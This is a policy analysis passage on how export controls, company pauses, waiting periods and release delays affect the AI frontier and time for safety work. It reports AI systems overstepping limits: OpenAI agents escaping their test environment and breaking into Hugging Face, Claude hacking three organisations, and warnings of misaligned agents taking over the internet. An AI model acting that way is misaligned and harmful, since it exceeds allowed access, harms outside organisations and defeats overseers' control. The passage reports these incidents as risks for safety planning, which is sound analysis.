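
Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the present lead. In the worked case, controls add three months to the lead each year, so a six-month lead would take two years to reach 12 months and six years to reach 24. He also warns that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, controls lengthen the lead too slowly to deal with that danger.

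A lead's advantage over other sources of delay is that the leader can choose when to use it. A nine-month lead could cover all of Bostrom's 3.6-month phase of rapid safety progress after AGI arrives, if no domestic rival was closer behind.

Parrack thinks Amodei's limit is too strict because it counts only the lead in research. By his figures, an American laboratory could match a Chinese laboratory's research speed with about 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If the United States lost some of its research lead while slowing down, its extra compute would help it recover. This argument depends on the controls holding, and it would be weaker if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart, an objection Parrack considers.

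Qian doubts that America would ever decide its lead was long enough. On a trip to Washington, she heard several people say that tighter controls would make the country more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. She concludes that the obstacle is largely psychological, because officials respond more to a general fear of China than to measurements of its models.

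Her main evidence is that the Chinese strengths people cite cannot change the frontier quickly. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips and memory. China's advantage in data is also doubtful. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and frontier laboratories now put most of their effort into post-training, which needs specialised data.

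Her argument fits the way American officials talk. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that every month therefore counted. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone who reasons this way will value a nine-month lead for the same reason as a six-month one, and will not use either to slow down.

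Qian may underestimate how much an uncertain measurement would deter a cautious official from slowing down. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag since 2023 range from four to 14 months, so a government that slowed by seven months based on the average could have misjudged its lead. A rule set in advance would address both problems. In the worked case, the leader could promise to keep its lead at six months by slowing down as much as the controls would otherwise add to it. It would then advance at three quarters of its normal speed, the same speed as the rival, and the frontier would be delayed by three months for each year that both the controls and the promise lasted.

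### Controls and cooperation

Controls may make a joint pause harder to negotiate. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and Beijing could restore its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut it out of global governance. If Beijing sees a slowdown as part of the same policy as the chip ban, it has reason to distrust an American offer to slow down together.

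The immediate diplomatic damage was small. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, earlier meetings in 2026 had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

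Controls could also lead China to negotiate. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending America's lead partly because it would increase American leverage in negotiations. A country that expects to fall further behind should be more willing to accept a common limit. Plan A's appeal to Chinese leaders rests on the same reasoning.

Beijing weakened that argument when it kept out hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell. This suggests that China will accept slower AI progress now to build its own chip industry. If so, an offer to relax the controls would be worth less to it. Much depends on whether Chinese leaders think the outcome will be decided within the ten years they need to catch up on chips. Alexander believes that they don't take superintelligence seriously, in which case neither a long lead nor a pause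 would seem urgent to them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises the more dangerous possibility that China would react badly to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

The controls also affect whether anyone could verify a pause. Inspectors would find it hard to use sales records to trace chips smuggled under false labels. But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must now keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors enforcing a pause would need much the same information.

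### What safety researchers get

| Input | Effect of export controls |
|---|---|
| Researchers | No change, since capability research in the leading country continues as before |
| Compute | Slightly more chips for American companies, which decide whether safety teams get any, and fewer for Chinese safety teams |
| Model access | No extra time with each frontier model, and hidden reasoning makes models harder for outsiders to study |
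| AI labour | No change in the leading country |
| Elapsed time | None at first, then up to nine months instead of six if the leader stops and the controls lapse, or twelve if they stay in force |

The figure in the last row is twelve months because a rival working at three quarters of its normal speed needs that long to make up a nine-month gap.

People defending against misuse can benefit even if the leader never slows down. In the worked case, they have nine months instead of six before Chinese developers, many of whom let anyone download their models, match the leader's current model. The three extra months help only if defenders have access to the leader's model and use it to repair weaknesses. American open-weight models, which the controls do not restrict, could shorten the nine months.

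## Delay when one developer or one country slows down alone

Export controls lengthen a lead, but a lead provides extra time only when the leader slows down. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without an agreement binding their rivals. Each company paused some kinds of work for a few weeks while other work continued.

### What the companies stopped

In July OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. On 18 August *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI gave a narrower account in *Path to Astra* (2026), saying that for two weeks it halted the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release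 its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to protecting its systems. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

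Competitors kept releasing models. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Both companies must have done most of the training before OpenAI's September pause, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up in response. They do show that a pause hurts a developer commercially before any change in who has the best methods.

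Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's November decision was different because no incident prompted it. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company now required better alignment and security before it trained another generation of models. It therefore delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

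Smaller experiments continued during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this research will recover some of the delay, though far from all of it, and warned that he will extend the pause if security isn't good enough by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

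According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic said it had already moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including senior technical leaders. The company had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also begun to check, before using major new algorithms in training, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

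Outsiders had reason to ask whether Anthropic's pause in pre-training was real. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, a whistleblower would come forward. Anthropic has since given independent evaluators access like an employee's, and they could settle the question more reliably than either argument.

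### How far a six-week pause moves the frontier

If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival in the worked case, nobody overtakes it during a six-week pause, and the frontier is delayed by as much as Anthropic is. That delay is shorter than the pause. If the pause stops the hardware half of progress while research on methods continues as usual, Anthropic loses about three weeks. It loses less if the January run uses chips that arrived in the meantime, and more if moving 100 people slows the research. If Anthropic is not the leader, its pause doesn't delay the frontier.

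OpenAI's pauses may have reduced the ground Anthropic lost by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about the same amount of time in the autumn. If two leaders each lose six weeks, they stay in the same order, but any third company gains on both.

A pause also costs a company less when it is short of chips. Siddiqui (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because use of Astra was straining its capacity. A pause in training can free chips to serve such customers, which reduces the commercial loss but does not help safety teams.

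### What a twelve-month stop would do

A company that stopped for a year would lose far more than its lead. The table applies the formula for a leader that stops alone, first to the company three months ahead and then to the country six months ahead.

| Who stops for 12 months | Pace of the follower | Delay of the frontier | Leader's position when it restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 3 months ahead | Normal | 3 months | 9 months behind |
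| Company, 3 months ahead | Half | 9 months | 3 months behind |
| Country, 6 months ahead | Normal | 6 months | 6 months behind |
| Country, 6 months ahead | Half | 12 months | Level |

The first row is more realistic for a company, because its closest rival gets little of its speed from drafting. In that case, the last nine months of the stop gain nothing and put the leader further behind.

Slowing down delays the frontier no longer than stopping does. If the leader works at half speed, a rival three months behind catches up after six months, and the frontier is then three months late. Slowing down still has an advantage over stopping, because the leader sees stronger models appear gradually and can study each one.

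Companies have accounted for this problem in their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

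The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to announcing any such change and to making it only if it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm.

Each exception is reasonable for one company, since a company that stops alone for longer than its lead lets a rival that may be less careful get ahead. But when every leading company has such an exception, the least careful one can loosen the rules for all of them. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a strict reading of the February rule would exclude almost every pause. The delay he chose in November was short enough that a company with a small lead could take it without falling behind.

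### When a lone pause is worth its risk

In the same discussion, a reader called RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether with a hypothetical example in which things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI first and a 60 percent chance if another company does. If Anthropic stopped, another company would go first and the chance would fall by 20 points.

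The same numbers give a test for shorter pauses. Assume that Anthropic would otherwise certainly be first. Let q be the chance that a pause costs it first place, and x the number of percentage points by which the pause improves its own chance of success. The pause is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × (80 + x) + q × 60 > 80

which simplifies to x > 20q / (1 − q). If the pause has a 10 percent chance of losing first place, it must add 2.2 points. If the chance is 25 percent, it must add 6.7. A complete stop, where q is close to 1, can never pass. The test therefore favours short pauses that improve the company's own work a great deal, and it becomes easier to pass when rivals slow down too, because q falls.

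The weak point is the 20-point difference between companies. Every developer may believe it is the careful one, and each would then have the same reason not to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough for its lead to be worth so much. Amodei argues that a leading company raises its competitors' standards, because job candidates and customers ask those competitors for the same practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as to better practices, and that others follow it in both. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place.

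OpenAI's response to Amodei's essay in November is a small test of whether one developer's delay influences others. Hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, which proposed shared standards but no matching delay. OpenAI had already paused in September, so this doesn't prove that Amodei's example failed.

### From voluntary pauses to rules

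OpenAI's statement describes a lack of information as well as of incentives. According to NDTV Profit, the company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that would pause if its rivals did needs a way to check whether they have. Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui noted that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. In his September essay, Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

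The two companies propose similar tests for when development may continue. OpenAI wants each developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before it passes certain capability thresholds, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders would struggle to compare their figures. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

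Amodei wants Congress to let a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute. He thinks self-regulation is insufficient because one company that ignored the standards could endanger the public.

A law that binds every American developer changes the worked case more than any promise by a single company. The nearest follower is then the rival country, which is six months behind, instead of the rival company, which is three months behind. A twelve-month stop therefore delays the frontier by six to twelve months instead of three.

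### A waiting period for new models

Amodei also proposes that for 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a much more capable model, it should not be allowed to use that model to build the next generation, apart from narrow exceptions for safety work. This limit would not stop any training. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, under which it uses a new model for safety, alignment and security but not to advance capabilities in the first 14 days after training it.

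The delay depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research with it runs s times as fast as with the old one, a company that waits H days loses

H × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. A model that makes research 1.5 times as fast costs its developer about five days under Anthropic's rule, and 20 to 30 days under the proposed law. A model that makes research three times as fast costs nine days under Anthropic's rule, and 40 to 60 under the law.

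The rule therefore does little while AI is a modest help to researchers and more as AI takes over their work. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. It also limits how fast an intelligence explosion could go. If each generation of AI had to wait 90 days before building the next, there could be at most about four big steps a year, however quickly the AI systems worked. Anthropic's version, with a 14-day wait, would allow 26, so it could not by itself hold back the kind of explosion that worries Davidson.

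A waiting period has the same weakness as any measure taken alone, because a rival without one gains the days the leader loses. At today's probable speed-ups, those losses are small compared with a three-month lead. Chen and colleagues' agents made large gains on well-defined alignment problems in 48 hours, so safety teams could make use of even a two-week head start with the better model.

### Delaying release instead of development

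A company can also finish a model and keep it from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This is a release delay, whereas putting off pre-training is a development delay. Holding a model back does not change the frontier, which includes unreleased models.

A release delay does affect followers, who can distil only from models they can access. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American laboratories tested each model for longer before releasing it, which is where it thinks American regulation is heading. If copying American models moves Chinese laboratories forward by about six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new material to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap between the two countries would probably remain and might widen.

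The result depends on how drafting works. The table shows how far the rival country is behind the leader's best internal model once the rival has adjusted, assuming as before that it would be twelve months behind if it relied only on its own research. In the first case, the rival always stays six months behind the newest public model, unless its own research would put it closer. The other two cases are the ones used earlier for a leader that stops.

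| Extra time before release | Rival trails public models by a fixed distance | Drafting closes half the distance | Drafting gives a constant boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The leader loses no ground in any row of the table, but the public would see its lead shrink. If drafting gives a constant boost and American companies hold their models for six months, Chinese models would match the best American model on sale, even though the leader's internal model was still six months ahead. Officials who judge the race by released models could then decide that the lead was gone and end the policy. The table also leaves out the theft of unreleased models.

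Holding models back would cost the laboratories revenue, which could slow development a little by leaving them less to spend on chips. ChinaTalk expects the laboratories to lose sales but doubts that those sales would necessarily go to Chinese companies.

Delaying a model's release protects people from its misuse by others, but does little to prevent it from causing harm inside the laboratory. An unreleased model had escaped its test environment before OpenAI's August pause. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require a risk assessment before a company starts training a frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before commercial release.

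### When a country limits its own developers

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, the United States does slow development by restricting what its companies use to make progress, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead by a large part but not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect.

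Suppose American laboratories must halve the compute they spend on developing stronger models. With effective compute growing 25-fold a year, the halving causes a one-time delay of 2.6 months. It also slows their research. If research speed follows the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, algorithmic progress over a year falls from six months' worth to 4.2, which adds 1.8 months of delay. After a year the laboratories are 4.3 months behind where they would have been.

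After one year, the American lead has shrunk from six months to 1.7 if China keeps its normal pace, and the frontier is 4.3 months late. If drafting closes half the distance, China slows as well and the lead is 3.8 months. In the second year, only the slower research reduces the lead further. By the end of that year, the lead is gone if China keeps its normal pace and is still about three months if China slows. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for about a year under either assumption, and for longer only if China depends heavily on drafting.

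A limit on automated research works differently. Suppose AI has doubled the speed at which American laboratories improve their algorithms, and a law forbids using it for that purpose. Algorithms then advance at half speed, and in the worked case the country loses three months over a year. The loss is larger if AI would otherwise have sped up research further, and a follower that automates without restriction would close the gap faster. Chinese laboratories would be less able to do this than American ones, because AI systems need chips to do research and Chinese laboratories have fewer of them.

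### Whether the United States can afford it

Parrack, whose ratio of American to Chinese compute is cited in the discussion of export controls, argues that the United States can run its research below full speed as long as it keeps deploying AI. Part of his reasoning is that rushing causes delays, so it saves less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A company that loses two six-week stretches in a year works for 40 weeks out of 52, or 77 percent of the time, so it would move slightly faster at a steady 80 percent of full speed with no accidents.

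If that is right, the losses from pacing are tolerable partly because pacing does not delay the frontier. The benefit is fewer accidents rather than extra time. The evidence comes from one company over a few bad months, and a slower company might have accidents too.

Parrack also thinks that a lead is worth little while a rival could steal the models behind it. American laboratories are not on course to protect their models from a determined government, and a slower pace would give them time to improve. This was one purpose of Anthropic's pause. A company that spends six weeks of a three-month lead making theft much harder may end up with a shorter but more secure lead.

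Parrack's remaining argument is that the United States would have far more compute than China for running AI. If China has one unit of compute, the United States has about nine. If China put half a unit into research and one American effort matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The United States could then run several AI systems defending its networks for every Chinese system attacking them. If three American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would be 15 to one. These ratios matter most if the two countries' systems are about equally capable, as Parrack assumes here.

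Parrack considers three ways in which his case could fail, and his own figures allow a rough test of each.

- China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs apart. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If that counterpart holds less than 29 percent of China's total, a project that pooled everything would have more compute than any such American laboratory. The United States would still have nine times as much overall, but it would need its companies to cooperate to use it.
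- Export controls might fail. If China's compute tripled, the advantage of one laboratory over another would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2. The American laboratory would then need 86 percent of its compute to match Chinese research, instead of 29 percent, and would have little left for safety.
- China might pull ahead by accident. An American laboratory doing research 1.9 times as fast could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months at full speed. But that figure assumes equally capable AI systems, and a country with better ones would get more research out of each chip.

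The effect of slowing down alone depends most on how fast Chinese research moves by itself. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, and overall progress follows research speed, an American laboratory that slowed to the Chinese speed would make 6.3 months of progress in a year. That would delay the frontier by 5.7 months, and China would not catch up through its own research in that time. The worked case instead assumes that the rival's own research keeps the leader's normal pace, so the same slowdown would use up a six-month lead in just under 13 months. Until somebody measures which assumption is closer to the truth, Amodei's limit, that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead, is the safer guide.

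### What safety researchers get

A company that slows down alone directly controls the first two inputs on the checklist, and Anthropic used its pause to increase the number of researchers. The table compares the three forms of delay.

| Input | One company delays development | One country limits development | Companies delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | More at that company if it moves staff, as Anthropic did, and no change at its rivals | More if laboratories move capability staff whose work the law restricts | Little change, apart from more staff to test finished models |
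| Compute | More only if the company gives safety teams the chips it frees, instead of its customers | More if the law or the companies reserve freed chips for safety | No change |
| Model access | Longer with the current best model inside the company, and for outsiders only if it admits evaluators | Longer with each model at every American laboratory | Longer for insiders before the public gets the model, and a later start for outside researchers |
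| AI labour | Better for safety teams during a waiting period in which capability teams can't use the new model | The same, at every company the law covers | No change |
| Elapsed time | 3 months in the worked case if the rival keeps its pace, and 9 if its pace halves | 6 to 12 months in the worked case for a complete stop | None |

Amodei thinks the time would be useful now, though it would not have been in 2023. Models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying them for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, which makes each month of access more useful.

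In the worked case, the rival company reaches the leader's old level after three months. Under Gan's assumed learning curve, the leader gets 6.6 months' worth of safety research in that time if it gives all its freed chips to safety, and 1.5 months' worth if it uses them to serve customers. From then on the rival has the strongest system, so the leader's discoveries reduce the risk only if the rival adopts them. A company that pauses alone can make adoption more likely by publishing what it learns while it is still ahead, when its rivals have most reason to copy it.
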